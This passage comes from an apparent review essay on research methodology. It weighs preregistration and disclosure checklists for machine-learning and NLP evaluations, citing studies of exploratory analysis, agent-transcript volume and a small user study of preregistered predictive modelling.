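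Dhar and colleagues' own review shows both the value and the limits of disclosure. They used two language models to label the concerns in 257 papers and a third to settle disagreements, all with the default settings of a commercial service. They did not preregister the review. Because they reported these choices, readers know about them, but readers cannot tell how other settings would have changed the labels. Dhar and colleagues also checked every paper by hand, which did more than disclosure could to reduce the risk that the choice of settings affected the labels.

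### Freedom to explore, empty answers and too much to read

Many useful findings come from looking at data without a firm hypothesis. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote Gelman and Loken, who wrote that they could never have formed their most important hypotheses in advance. The 2023 dialogue gives the example of researchers who found that a multilingual model transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structures. They could hardly have known beforehand which language features would matter.

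Preregistration allows exploratory work as long as researchers label it as such. The protocol for future models even allows unlimited exploration before researchers file the plan. The more serious worry in the dialogue is that reviewers will prefer registered studies, which would lead students to choose safe, predictable hypotheses. Søgaard and colleagues therefore want to require preregistration only for confirmatory research where a false result could do serious harm, such as work on medical or legal decisions. They argue that mistakes elsewhere in NLP do little harm because other researchers quickly correct them. That argument is weaker for a developer's private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat. If the risk of serious harm is the standard, tests for dangerous capabilities are among the best candidates for preregistration.

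Another objection to checklists is that authors can complete them without changing anything. *SHARP*, for example, disclosed its missing error bars in its checklist, which informed readers but did not strengthen the evidence for the paper's claims. Thomas and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that checklists have limited effect because they rely on authors' self-reports.

Full disclosure can also give readers more than they can examine. Pilditch and colleagues analysed an agent run that involved 79 deployments of helper agents and 13 million tokens. Reading all of it would take about 650 hours, at three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. They warn that reviewers' time cannot grow as fast as the transcripts. A short dated plan makes the reader's job easier, because readers can compare it with the final report to see which analyses the researchers added or dropped.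 Readers still need logs to find problems that nobody thought to include in the plan.

### Whether either practice has changed results

There is little direct evidence from machine learning. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest look at researchers' behaviour. In its two-stage procedure, researchers register the question, data, metric and baselines before training, then register the final model and any changes to the first plan before opening the test data.

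Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use a preregistered plan to predict depression among teenagers from survey answers, in 90-minute sessions. Several students needed reminders to commit to definite choices, and without the plan they would probably have tried two ways of framing the problem and kept the one that performed better. The plan also kept one student from using results to choose a method for filling in missing answers, but it held the student to the registered method even after the student decided that another was better.

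Hofman and colleagues then asked what the students would do if the test score was disappointing. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described steps that would reuse the test data, which would make the final score too optimistic unless they reported the reuse. Because the study had no comparison group and the situation was hypothetical, it cannot show how much preregistration would change published scores.

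Evidence from other fields is mixed. Søgaard and colleagues cite Strømland (2019), which found that greater reliance on preregistration improves effect size estimates, and Bakker and colleagues (2020), which found that registered plans still leave plenty of room for p-hacking. Thomas and colleagues showed experimentally that commitment can stop some manipulations, but they carried out the manipulations themselves.

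There is even less evidence on checklists. The three model reports in the STREAM comparison date from April to June 2025, before the checklist came out, so they provide only a baseline. Scoring the same companies' later reports would show whether they now disclose more. Independent evaluators would also have to rerun the tests to find out whether the results have become more reliable, and check whether the best-documented scores can be reproduced more often than the others.
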